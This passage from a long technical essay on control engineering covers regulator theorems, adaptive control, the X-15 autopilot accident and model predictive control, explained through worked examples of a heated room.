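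Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, define a good regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, and this mapping from states to responses is all that "model" means in the theorem. If varying responses to the same state led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always producing the likelier outcome. If they all led to the same outcome, the variation would be unnecessary. The thermostat rule "on below 20 °C, otherwise off" already maps each temperature to a heater setting, so the theorem gives no reason to expect any further model inside the thermostat.

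John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a regulator which just copied its input to its output could count as a model by this standard. Wentworth proves a stronger result under stricter conditions. The regulator has to make optimal decisions and store as little as possible. It receives some information early and more later, and the later information determines which of many different tasks it faces. Such a regulator has to store exactly the probability distribution over the system's states that the early information implies. A room controller might be in this position if it had to summarise a week of readings before finding out whether the household wanted steady warmth, low bills or a hot room by seven. A thermostat does not meet the conditions, because it has a single task and gets a fresh reading each time.

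Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any system that keeps things within an acceptable range as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having one belief that never changes. For the thermostat with hysteresis, an observer could attribute the belief that the temperature is between 19.4 and 20.5 °C when the heater is on, and the belief that it is between 19.5 and 20.6 °C when the heater is off. Virgo and colleagues stress that such a model belongs as much to the observer as to the device.

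### Whether controllers need models

Kennaway later debated the usefulness of models with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in a forum thread about the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's use of control theory. They agreed that a controller can work without a model, but Kennaway denied that it is a fundamental principle of control engineering that controllers benefit from having one. A model of the room can help an engineer place the thermostat and choose the heater, but Kennaway knew of no way that containing a model would make the thermostat itself control better.

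Byrnes replied that a controller with a model can try out future heater settings in simulation, and that every wrong prediction gives detailed information for improving the model. He imagined a thermostat with a camera and a huge computer, which learns that cocktail glasses mean a party is about to start. The guests will overheat the room and there is no air conditioning, so the thermostat lets the room cool beforehand. If it minimises squared deviations from the target temperature, being 2 degrees too cold before the party and 8 too warm during it (4 + 64 = 68) is better than being on target before and 10 too warm during it (100). Kennaway thought this was a lot of machinery for a job that a bimetallic strip and a pair of contacts can do. Byrnes agreed that nobody should build it, and offered the brain's regulation of the body as a more realistic case.

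Kennaway is right that a model would add little in an ordinary room with a thermometer that responds quickly and a strong enough heater. The example with the delayed thermometer supports Byrnes, because a one-line model cuts the response time to a new setpoint from 90 minutes to 20. But the PI controller eventually reaches the setpoint without a model, so even in this case the model is useful but not necessary.

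### A test for an explicit model

A workable test for whether a controller contains a model of the plant is whether it stores parameters that someone can read out, change, and use to predict the effect of an action the controller did not take.

| What people call a model | Example in the room | Can someone read it out and change it in the device? | Does it predict the effect of an action not taken? |
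|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking quantity | Integral term at 0.833 | Yes | No |
| Designer's model | Equation on the engineer's computer | No, the device lacks it | Yes, for the engineer |
| Model run alongside the plant | 0.9, 0.1 and 3 in a Smith predictor | Yes | Yes |
| Model the controller estimates | The same numbers, revised from data | Yes | Yes |
| Model for comparing actions | The same equation, run on several candidate settings | Yes | Yes, and the controller uses these predictions |

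If the household installs a heater twice as strong, an engineer can correct the Smith predictor's predictions by changing the 3 in its equation to 6. The engineer can also set u = 0 in the equation to calculate how fast the room would cool with the heater off, although the predictor never does this itself. A PID controller has no parameter for the heater's strength. The engineer could lower its gains to suit the new heater, but still couldn't calculate the next hour's temperature from them.

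The test becomes harder to apply when someone simplifies the formula. Take a controller that starts from the late reading, uses the room's equation to step it forward 20 minutes, and multiplies the resulting error by 0.2. Multiplied out, its law is

u = 3.81 − 0.162 × (late reading) − 0.54 × (power before last) − 0.6 × (last power)

This version produces the same heater power, but the 0.9 and the 3 no longer appear in it. Someone who knew how the engineer derived the law could recover them, since 0.54/0.6 is 0.9, but someone who saw only the four numbers might not realize that they contained a model. Under the test, the model is explicit in the original program but not in the simplified one, even though the two behave identically. Applying the test therefore requires looking inside the controller, which is much harder when the numbers came from training and no engineer can explain them.

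## Adaptive control

If the household replaces its heater with one four times as strong, ten minutes at full power add 12 °C instead of 3, and the critical gain falls from 0.63 to 0.16. A PID controller with a proportional gain of 0.2 then makes the room swing between too hot and too cold until someone lowers its settings, whereas an adaptive controller lowers its own settings.

An adaptive controller adds a second feedback loop. The inner loop sets the heater power as before. The outer loop measures how well the inner loop is working and changes the inner loop's parameters. Designers usually make the outer loop slower, because it takes several readings to distinguish badly chosen gains from a door left open.

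The relay tuner described earlier also changes a controller's gains, but only when someone presses the button. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) calls this automatic tuning and reserves "adaptation" for continuous adjustment based on regularly measured signals.

### The MIT rule

Early work on adaptive control was on aircraft. The same elevator movement has a much larger effect in dense air at high speed than in thin air, so fixed gains suit only part of a flight. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed a remedy now called the MIT rule. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) find the rule's main idea in every adaptive method since.

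The designer first writes a reference model, an equation that computes how the plant should respond to each command. The error e is now the plant's actual output minus the reference model's output. To make the squared error small, take half of it, e²/2, and ask how it changes with a controller parameter θ. Its slope is e × ∂e/∂θ, where ∂e/∂θ is the change in the error per unit change in θ. The rule moves θ down that slope:

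dθ/dt = −γ × e × ∂e/∂θ

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, running while the plant operates.

Åström works through a small example. The plant is dy/dt = −y + 0.5u, and the reference model is dy_m/dt = −2y_m + 2c, where c is the command. The control law has two adjustable gains:

u = θ₁c − θ₂y

Substituting the control law into the plant's equation gives dy/dt = −(1 + 0.5θ₂)y + 0.5θ₁c, which matches the reference model when θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. An engineer who knew the plant could enter those values directly, but the controller does not contain the plant's coefficients, 1 and 0.5, so it has to reach the values by adjusting θ₁ and θ₂.

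There is a difficulty, because the exact formulas for ∂e/∂θ₁ and ∂e/∂θ₂ also contain the plant's unknown numbers. The usual way out is to assume that the gains are already nearly right. The closed loop then responds almost like the reference model, whose numbers the designer does know, and the remaining unknown factor of 0.5 can go into γ. The result is

dθ₁/dt = −γ × e × y_m

dθ₂/dt = γ × e × (smoothed y)

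where the smoothing has the same time constant as the reference model. If the output rises above the reference after a positive command, θ₁ falls and θ₂ rises, and both changes bring the output down. The designer still has to know the sign of the 0.5. With the wrong sign, every adjustment would make the error worse.

The gains may not reach 4 and 2. Under a constant command, the plant settles at the commanded value whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2, so gains of 2 and 0, or 3 and 1, also give zero error. With 2 and 0, the plant takes twice as long to respond as the reference model, but this shows up only when the command changes. Commands have to vary enough to expose such differences, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

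### Reference models and plant models

The name "reference model" is misleading here, because the model describes how the plant should behave, not how it does behave. If wear halved the effect of the input, from 0.5 to 0.25, the ideal gains would become 8 and 4, but the reference model would stay the same. The model also doesn't include u, so no one can use it to calculate what an untried input would do to the plant. It therefore fails the test for an explicit plant model. It is closer to a setpoint, but it specifies the whole path of the response instead of only the final value.

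Direct adaptation adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ without estimating the plant. An indirect controller builds an explicit plant model by estimating the plant's two numbers, a and b, then computes the gains as θ₁ = 2/b and θ₂ = (2 − a)/b. Dividing by b creates a new hazard. If the estimate of b passes through 0.01 on its way to 0.5, θ₁ briefly becomes 200. L1 adaptive control, a more recent method, replaces the division with a filter that gradually approaches the same answer. Engineers have tested it on several airplanes.

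### Self-tuning regulators

A self-tuning regulator runs an estimator and a design calculation at every reading. Suppose wear has cut the strength of the room's heater from 3 to 2, but the controller still stores an estimate of 3. The rest of its equation for the room is correct. The room is at 20 °C and the heater is at half power.

The controller predicts 18 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 20 °C for the next reading. The thermometer reads 19.5 °C, so the prediction error is −0.5. Recursive least squares, the standard estimator, multiplies this error by

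K = Pu/(1 + Pu²)

and adds the result to the estimate. P is the variance of the estimate, expressed as a multiple of the noise variance. If P starts at 4, K is 1 and the estimate drops from 3 to 2.5. P itself falls to P/(1 + Pu²) = 2, because the reading has supplied some information. As in the Kalman filter, a more uncertain estimate gets a larger correction.

Next comes the design calculation. The controller finds the power that would bring the room to exactly 20 °C if the heater's strength were 2.5:

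u = (20 − 0.9 × 19.5 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.78

The real strength is 2, so the room reaches only 19.6 °C. The estimate drops again, to 2.2, and the next two readings are 19.8 and 19.9 °C. Since P keeps shrinking, the estimate would adjust more and more slowly to later changes in the heater, so practical versions gradually discount old data.

The design step uses 2.5 as if it were the true strength, whatever the value of P. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. For a linear plant with known parameters, substituting an estimated state for the true one is optimal under standard assumptions. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, points out that extending the principle to unknown parameters is only a convenient assumption and does not guarantee optimality.

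A self-tuning controller can reach the right control law even when its model of the plant is wrong. Kalman proposed such a controller in 1958 and built a special-purpose computer for it, but according to Åström it never worked. The version that Åström and Björn Wittenmark published in 1973 took about 35 lines of code. Its estimation model left out correlations in the noise, which normally biases the estimates. Yet simulations, and then a proof, showed that if the estimates converged, the regulator could still arrive at the control law that minimizes the variance of the output.

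Also in 1973, a computer in Lund used such a regulator to run an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 km away, over a telephone line and a home-made modem. Production rose by 15%. On ships, self-tuning autopilots cut fuel consumption by 3%.

Later theory explains part of this success. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof for linear plants with quadratic costs. If the first estimates are accurate enough, the total extra cost of using certainty equivalence instead of knowing the plant from the start grows only as the square root of time, so the average extra cost per step shrinks toward zero.

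Good control can also leave the estimator with too little information. Suppose the controller has to estimate both the heater's strength b and the fraction c of the temperature difference that the room loses per step. While the room stays at 20 °C on half power, the readings show only that 15c = 0.5b. The true values, c = 0.1 and b = 3, fit this equation, but so do c = 0.2 and b = 6. Only a change in the heater power or the weather can distinguish between these pairs.

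### Dual control

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum argued that the inputs to an uncertain plant serve both to direct it and to investigate it. He called this dual control.

Another example from Åström shows the conflict between the two jobs. At each step the plant's output y changes by b × u plus noise of variance 1, and the aim is to keep y near zero. The output is now 1, and the estimate of b is 1 with a variance of 4. Certainty equivalence gives u = −1, which would cancel the current output if b were 1. But b may be far from 1, so the expected squared output at the next step is 5. Cautious control minimizes that expectation with the uncertainty in b included, which gives u = −0.2 and an expected squared output of 1.8.

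The cautious input makes later control harder because it reveals less about b. An input of −1 would reduce the variance of the estimate of b from 4 to 0.8, whereas −0.2 reduces it only to 3.4. If b also drifts over time, the cautious controller can get stuck in a loop in which uncertainty makes its inputs small, small inputs yield little information, and the uncertainty grows further. Ritschel calls this the turn-off phenomenon and considers cautious control unsuitable for plants whose parameters vary a lot.

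An exact dual controller minimizes the expected cost over many steps and takes into account how each input will affect its later estimates. It may accept a larger error now to control better afterwards. The cost function needs no separate reward for information, because better estimates already reduce later errors.

The calculation works backward from the last step and has to cover every situation the controller might reach. Each situation is described by the plant's state, the estimates and their uncertainty, which Åström collectively calls the hyperstate. In the small example, the hyperstate has three numbers, which rescaling reduces to two, so a computer can tabulate the solution on a grid of 128 by 128 points. For the room with unknown b and c, the hyperstate has six numbers: the temperature, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. A grid of the same resolution would have more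 than 4 trillion points, each requiring an optimization at every step, and there is no general formula to avoid this work.

Practical controllers approximate the solution. Some add a small test signal to the input, and others never let the input fall below a minimum size. According to Matni and colleagues, the approximation methods that grew out of this problem eventually became modern reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton and colleagues described reinforcement learning as direct adaptive optimal control in a 1992 paper.

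### Instability and parameter drift

The MIT rule can make a stable plant unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this to the lag between measuring an error and adjusting the parameters. A parameter change takes time to affect the output, and meanwhile the rule keeps responding to errors that its earlier changes may already have corrected. A value of γ that works for small commands can also fail for large ones, because the rule multiplies the error by another signal and both grow with the command. Doubling the command makes the initial adaptation four times as fast.

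From the mid-1960s, engineers replaced the rule with laws whose stability they could prove. For Åström's first example, it is enough to remove the smoothing:

dθ₁/dt = −γ × e × c

dθ₂/dt = γ × e × y

The proof uses a suitably weighted sum of the squared error and the squared distances of the gains from their ideal values. Under these laws the sum changes at a rate of −2e², so it never increases, and the error goes to zero for any positive γ. By 1980 several groups had proved stability for much broader classes of plant.

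The proofs assumed that the designer knew the complexity of the plant, but real plants always have some extra fast dynamics. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) tested what happens when that assumption fails by simulating a plant nominally as simple as Åström's, but with a fast, well-damped oscillation that the adaptive law did not allow for. With a constant command of 0.3, a sinusoidal disturbance of about 0.0000056 in the measured output eventually made the system unstable. They chose a disturbance frequency at which the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the disturbance.

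A constant disturbance of 0.000003, with the command at zero, also led to instability. When the command is zero, the reference output is also zero, so e equals the measured y and the adaptive law above changes θ₂ at a rate of γy². Because y² is never negative, any lasting offset in the measurement keeps increasing θ₂, much as an error that the heater cannot remove winds up the integral term. This would be harmless in the nominal plant, where the loop is stable at every positive feedback gain, but the extra dynamics make the loop unstable above a gain of about 17. In the simulation, the output appeared to settle for a long time while the gain slowly rose toward that limit.

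Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they examined could be used with confidence. Every real plant has small disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, so this was a serious objection to the stability proofs, though not to adaptation as such. Researchers responded with two kinds of remedy. One requires commands that vary enough to keep the parameters from drifting. The other changes the adaptive law. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this change to regularization in machine learning, where a penalty discourages extreme parameter values.

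### The X-15

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller happened in flight and involved Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot, which was installed on one of the three X-15 rocket planes. The X-15 flew as high as 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, then descended into air where they were very powerful.

The design developed from an on-off controller. In 1959, Honeywell's H. Schuck explained, in remarks that Åström reproduces, that an aircraft would follow a reference model closely if the gain between them was high enough. An ordinary linear loop would be unstable at such a high gain. Honeywell therefore used a bang-bang servo, which applied full power in one direction or the other, and then looked for ways to reduce the resulting oscillation.

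An on-off switch has no gain setting to adjust, but its effective gain (its power swing divided by the temperature swing) already adapts to the heater's strength. In the relay test, the effective gain equalled the example room's critical gain of 0.63. If the heater were twice as strong, and the night cold enough that half power still held the room at 20 °C, the temperature swing would double. The effective gain would then halve to 0.32, which is the critical gain with the new heater.

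The X-15's autopilot, the MH-96, had an explicit variable gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how a gain changer raised the gain until the system began to oscillate, then held the oscillation below a preset amplitude. The MH-96 was designed to fly at the edge of instability, which Ziegler and Nichols had used only for a brief test. It flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier during re-entry.

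But the amplitude of the oscillation did not always indicate the right gain. Electrical noise and pilot commands could drive the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose too high. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because pitch and roll control shared the same tail surfaces and pitch control was using all of their available movement.

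On November 15, 1967, about a minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin near Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin into an inverted dive. The autopilot then began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

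Accounts differ on how much of this was due to adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced most of the events in a simulation and found that the MH-96's gain adjustments were inadequate. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight. However, they represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did.

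Barshi, Statler and Orr give a fuller account, based on telemetry, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. They identify the arcing as the trigger and the adaptive gain design as a contributing factor, and fault ground control for not aborting the flight despite having clear signs of trouble. They conclude that the autopilot's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Switching the autopilot off when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented this, so adaptation probably removed the last chance of surviving the accident.

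Adaptive flight control continued after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrowed concepts from the X-15.

### The meaning of "adaptive"

Engineers disagreed from the start about which controllers to call adaptive. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender proposed calling a controller adaptive if it monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many later definitions differed over what had to change, in response to what, how quickly, and from whose viewpoint. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba applied the word to problems in which the designer knows very little about the plant or the statistics of its disturbances, so whether the word applies depends partly on what the designer knows.

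Gain scheduling is a borderline case of adaptive control. A gain-scheduled autopilot, for example, changes its parameters by looking them up in a table according to altitude and speed, but nothing in the controller detects poor performance if the table is wrong. Ritschel includes gain scheduling among the schools of adaptive control but notes that it lacks this feedback from performance. Åström lists it separately from adaptation.

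Another awkward consequence of Drenick and Shahbender's definition is that it arguably covers ordinary integral control. The MIT rule can be used to adjust the reset r in the room's proportional law with a reset, u = 0.2 × (20 − T) + r. The room's settling temperature rises by 30/7, or about 4.3 °C, per unit of r, so the rule changes r at each step by 4.3γ × (20 − T). With γ = 0.0117, that change is 0.05 times the error, which is the integral term of the earlier PI controller.

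### Parameters as stored state

Conversely, an adaptive controller can be redescribed as a fixed one. Åström's controller with the MIT rule stores four changing numbers: θ₁, θ₂, the reference model's output and the smoothed y. The formulas that update them and compute u never change, so an engineer can call the whole device one fixed nonlinear control law with four numbers of memory, with θ₁ and θ₂ as slowly changing state variables. The device behaves the same under either description. The exact dual controller is already a single fixed law that acts on the hyperstate.

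The word "slowly" does not give a sharp boundary either. Raising γ makes the parameters change faster, but there is no particular value at which they stop being parameters.

Even under this redescription, the two controllers use their memory differently. A PI controller adds its stored sum to the output, which shifts the heater power by the same amount at every temperature and leaves its response to an extra degree of error unchanged. An adaptive controller multiplies a measurement by a stored number, so experience can change how strongly it responds. If the heater were four times as strong, no value of the PI controller's sum would stop the oscillation, because the 0.2 that multiplies the error would be too large. A suitable adaptive controller can reduce that number. A definition of agency that requires adapting when the effects of actions change could use this difference, but it would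 need to specify which changes count.

The distinction between direct and indirect adaptation also holds when the adapted parameters are called "state". In the self-tuning room controller, someone can still use the estimated heater strength of 2.5 to calculate what full power would do next. In the direct controller, θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2 are not enough on their own to predict what the plant would do.

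In all these controllers, an engineer sets the objective (the reference model, the setpoint or the cost). The outer loop can change the gains or the estimates, but not the objective. The MIT rule reduces a squared error step by step, which counts as search if following a slope is enough, but not if the controller must compare alternatives.

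## Model predictive control and search over action sequences

Suppose a room is at 17 °C and people will arrive in 30 minutes. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on at once. Some of that early heat will leak out before anyone arrives, so it might be cheaper to wait ten minutes. To find out, a controller has to predict the results of different heating schedules, which on-off, PID and self-tuning controllers do not do. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a plant model to simulate possible schedules and picks the cheapest.

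### The receding-horizon algorithm

At every reading, the controller goes through the same steps:

1. Estimate the plant's present state from the measurements, often with an observer such as the Kalman filter.
2. Use the plant model to predict the result of a whole sequence of inputs.
3. Find the sequence with the lowest cost among those that respect the limits.
4. Apply the first input of that sequence.
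5. Discard the rest, wait for the next reading and start again.

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write the third step as an optimization problem. In slightly simplified form, the controller chooses the inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} to minimize

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

subject to

x₀ = the estimated present state

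x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

h(x_k, u_k) ≥ 0

Here x_k is the predicted state after k steps, and f is the plant model. N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller plans ahead. The stage cost ℓ scores each step, and the terminal cost V scores the final predicted state. The function h expresses the limits, such as a heater's maximum power or the highest temperature allowed in the room.

The controller discards most of each plan because the next reading will provide new information about disturbances and model errors. The end of the horizon keeps moving ahead as the controller runs, so engineers also call the method receding-horizon control.

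### Eight ways to heat the room

Suppose the heater can only be on or off for each of the three ten-minute steps. The controller minimizes the squared difference between 20 °C and the temperature at arrival, plus 0.5 for each step of heating. In the notation above, N is 3, ℓ is 0.5u, V is the squared difference, and f is the room's equation. There are only eight possible sequences, so the controller can try them all.

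| Heater in the three steps | Temperature at arrival (°C) | Squared miss | Heating cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 13.7 | 39.09 | 0 | 39.09 |
| off, off, on | 16.7 | 10.58 | 0.5 | 11.08 |
| off, on, off | 16.4 | 12.62 | 0.5 | 13.12 |
| on, off, off | 16.2 | 14.61 | 0.5 | 15.11 |
| **off, on, on** | **19.4** | **0.30** | **1.0** | **1.30** |
| on, off, on | 19.2 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.68 |
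| on, on, off | 18.9 | 1.26 | 1.0 | 2.26 |
| on, on, on | 21.9 | 3.53 | 1.5 | 5.03 |

The best sequence is off, on, on, so the controller leaves the heater off and repeats the calculation ten minutes later with two steps to go. A thermostat produces on, on, off, which heats for as long but leaves the room half a degree colder when people arrive. A step of heating raises the arrival temperature by 3 °C if it comes last, 2.7 °C if second and 2.43 °C if first, because the room has longer to lose the heat from earlier steps.

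The comparison is a little unfair because the thermostat has no information about when people will arrive. If they were already in the room and the cost counted the squared miss at all three readings, on, on, off would have the lowest cost of the eight sequences, at 3.88. The thermostat would produce the same sequence as the planner without comparing alternatives.

### Horizon, terminal cost and limits

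If the horizon is too short, the controller misses later consequences. With a horizon of one step and no terminal cost before the arrival, heating would cost 0.5 in each of the first two steps and bring no benefit within the horizon. The controller would leave the heater off until the last ten minutes, and people would arrive to a room at 16.7 °C.

A good terminal cost can make up for a short horizon. Suppose the terminal cost, V, is the lowest possible cost of everything still to come. Leaving the heater off for the first step takes the room to 15.8 °C, from which the cheapest continuation costs 1.30. Turning it on takes the room to 18.8 °C, from which the cheapest continuation costs 1.18, but the step itself costs 0.5, for a total of 1.68. The controller now correctly chooses "off" with a one-step horizon. The exact V is usually as hard to compute as the full problem, so designers approximate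 it. According to Reiter and colleagues, many set the terminal cost to zero and use a longer horizon, which takes more computation.

Limits can also make the problem impossible to solve. If the room is at 15 °C and must reach 19 °C in ten minutes, but full power only brings it to 17 °C, no sequence of actions works. A solver that treats 19 °C as a strict limit returns no answer. Designers therefore often let the plan break such a limit but penalize the violation heavily, so that the controller gets as close to the limit as it can.

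### How controllers find the minimum

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible. A day of ten-minute on-off decisions has 2¹⁴⁴ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and a heater that accepts any power between 0 and 1 has infinitely many.

If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic and bowl-shaped, the controller has to solve a quadratic program. Such a problem has no false minima, and standard software solves it reliably. One kind of solver guesses which inputs will be at their limits. Suppose the room's heater now accepts any power, and the solver guesses full power for the last two steps. If u is the power in the first step, the cost is

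(0.55 − 2.43u)² + 0.5u + 1

The slope of this expression is zero at u = 0.18. The solver then checks its guess by confirming that lowering either of the other two settings would raise the cost. The best plan is therefore 0.18, 1, 1, which brings the room to 19.9 °C with a cost of 1.10.

This version also shows how the controller uses feedback. The plan predicts a temperature of 16.4 °C after the first step. If the sun comes out and the next reading is 16.8 °C, the new calculation lowers the second setting from 1 to 0.87.

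Gradient methods start with one plan and improve it. If the starting plan keeps the heater off throughout, the cost is 39.1. The solver calculates how the cost would change with each of the three settings and adjusts them all to lower it. One step of a suitable size gives settings of 0.60, 0.67 and 0.74 and lowers the cost to 1.61. Hundreds of smaller adjustments then lead to 0.18, 1 and 1. Methods that also use the curvature of the cost need fewer steps, but each step takes more computation. On nonlinear plants, all these methods can end at a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall. Some fast controllers make only one improvement per reading and apply the result before it has converged.

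Sampling methods draw many plans at random, simulate each one and score it. The simplest method keeps the best plan. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, keeps the plans with the best scores, draws the next batch around them and repeats. Sampling needs only a simulator, so it suits robots, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot or hand touches something. But the number of samples needed grows quickly with the horizon and the number of motors.

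Recent robot planners can repeat their search dozens of times a second. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a planner for legged robots that draws 1,024 samples per plan and makes 33 plans a second. With 512 samples it made 53 plans a second but found no feasible plan at five steps of the test maneuver. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) describes a robot that braces itself as it reaches and replans about 34 times a second. Of the three sampling methods compared, the cross-entropy method worked over the widest range of planning rates and model errors. The robot established and held its brace in 24 of 43 trials with six bracing terms in the cost function, and in 15 of 15 with all nine.

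### From refineries to general use

The idea predates the computers that made it practical. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces it to A. I. Propoi's 1963 moving-horizon controller and to Lee and Markus's 1967 textbook, which describes measuring the state, computing a plan very rapidly, using the first portion of the plan, and repeating the process.

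Jacques Richalet and colleagues in France described the first industrial applications of the idea at a conference in 1976 and in a journal paper in 1978. Their program found its inputs by iteration and checked the limits as it went. It brought in an extra $150,000 a year on a refinery's distillation column.

Charles Cutler developed a separate version, dynamic matrix control, at Shell. Skogestad and Adams (2025) published his 1969 thesis proposal in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*. In it, Cutler proposed a controller that moves its inputs "on the basis of a profit criterion" instead of minimizing an error, and allows the "planning" of future moves. He was able to test the idea in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. As process manager of the catalytic cracking unit, he didn't need anyone's permission to run the test. He and Brian Ramaker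 presented the method in 1979 and published it in 1980.

By the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, the method was routine in refineries. Rawlings, in *MPC*, reproduces their count of 4,542 industrial applications, 1,985 of them in refining. The problems also grew larger. In 2010 Cutler described a new controller for an ammonia plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller adjusted 41 inputs to manage 160 measured quantities. It ran every ten seconds, and each run took less than half a second. If each input could only be on or off, a single step would have more than 2 trillion possible combinations.

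### Whether solving equations is search

A controller that tries eight action sequences, or 1,024 random ones, is clearly searching. Gradient methods hold only one plan at a time, but they repeatedly replace it with a better one. A solver that guesses which limits apply also tries possibilities and rejects some. All three methods generate candidates and keep those that score well.

Cutler and Ramaker's original method is harder to classify. It ignored limits, so the best plan was the solution of a least-squares problem, which a formula gives directly. Engineers could do most of the calculation in advance. As Qin and Badgwell point out, the controller needed to store only the part of the result that gives the first move. While it ran, it multiplied predicted errors by stored numbers and never scored a plan. Limits changed this, because the controller cannot know in advance which of them will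 matter. In 1983 Shell engineers described a version that solved a quadratic program at each step. (For some plants, engineers can solve even the problem with limits in advance for every state, which leaves only a function to evaluate, as Borrelli (2003) explains in *Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems*.)

The room gives a small example. If the controller plans one step ahead and the cost is only the squared miss, the best power within the heater's limits makes the next temperature exactly 20 °C:

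u = (20 − 0.9T − 0.5)/3

The program that evaluates this formula gives the same answer as comparing all the available power levels, but it never compares any two of them. The formula simplifies to u = 0.5 + 0.3 × (20 − T), a proportional law with a reset. If evaluating the original formula counts as search because it computes the minimum of a cost over the available options, it is not obvious why evaluating the simplified one doesn't.

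One difference is that the first formula uses an explicit model, in which the 3 is the heater's strength, while the simplified law does not. If the first formula counts as search, then search appears earlier in the series, because the self-tuning regulator solves the same equation with its latest estimate of the heater's strength. But that regulator chooses a single input. Search over sequences of inputs first appears with MPC, and under the stricter meaning of search, which requires candidates, only in versions that solve the problem while they run.

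### Costs without a setpoint

The cost function in the eight-sequence example still contains a target, 20. Engineers call this tracking MPC because it penalizes distance from a target. Economic MPC instead minimizes something people want less of, such as spending or energy use, and its cost function need not include a target.

Suppose the household only requires the room to stay at 19 °C or above, and heat will cost three times as much after the next ten minutes. The room is at 19 °C now. Holding it there for half an hour takes a constant power of 0.467, which costs 0.467 + 3 × 0.467 + 3 × 0.467 = 3.27. The cheapest plan uses powers of 1, 0 and 0.455 in the three ten-minute steps. It heats the room to 20.6 °C while heat is cheap, lets it cool to 19.0 °C, and then uses enough power to keep it there. This takes 4% more heat but costs 2.36, or 28% less. No one specified the 20.6 °C peak, and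 the controller would choose a different one if prices or the weather changed.

Ellis and Alanqar (2018), in *Formulation and Application of an Economic Model Predictive Control Scheme for Thermostats*, apply this idea to a standard thermostat. The occupant gives a comfort range, and the controller plans two days ahead in 15-minute steps to minimize the power bill, using the building's walls and furniture to store heat or cold. It sends its choice to the thermostat as a setpoint, so the same number is the controller's action and the thermostat's target. Ellis and Alanqar tested the scheme in simulation.

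A controller that saves money by keeping the temperature at the edge of a comfort range will sometimes let it go outside, because forecasts are imperfect. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set a budget for these violations in Kelvin-hours. One Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour. The controller keeps a running sum of the budget minus the violations, widening the range when the sum is positive and tightening it when the sum is negative. The sum works much like PID's integral term, except that it adjusts the limits of the search.

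In a simulated one-zone building, the controller was given a budget equivalent to an average violation of 0.02 °C. It used 31.9% less energy than the building's default controller and violated the range 36.2% less. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, violations stayed close to or below the budget. Those tests are good evidence that the budget works in a real home, but the 31.9% saving comes from simulation.

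### A field test in an occupied house

A better test of real savings took place in a 1920s Indiana house with a heat pump. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 23 days of MPC operation from February and March 2023. The controller planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps. Its cost function added the price of energy, a charge for the highest power in the plan, and a penalty for every degree-hour away from the occupants' preferred temperature, which was 18 °C at night and 20 °C otherwise. After each calculation, it sent the next planned temperature to the thermostat, rounded to half a degree.

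The controller also searched for one number in its own cost function. Every 12 hours it simulated the house with a range of discomfort prices and took the lowest one predicted to keep average dissatisfaction below 10%. The engineers had written the rule for doing this, along with factors that raised the price by day and cut it at night. (Controllers can also learn such costs from data.)

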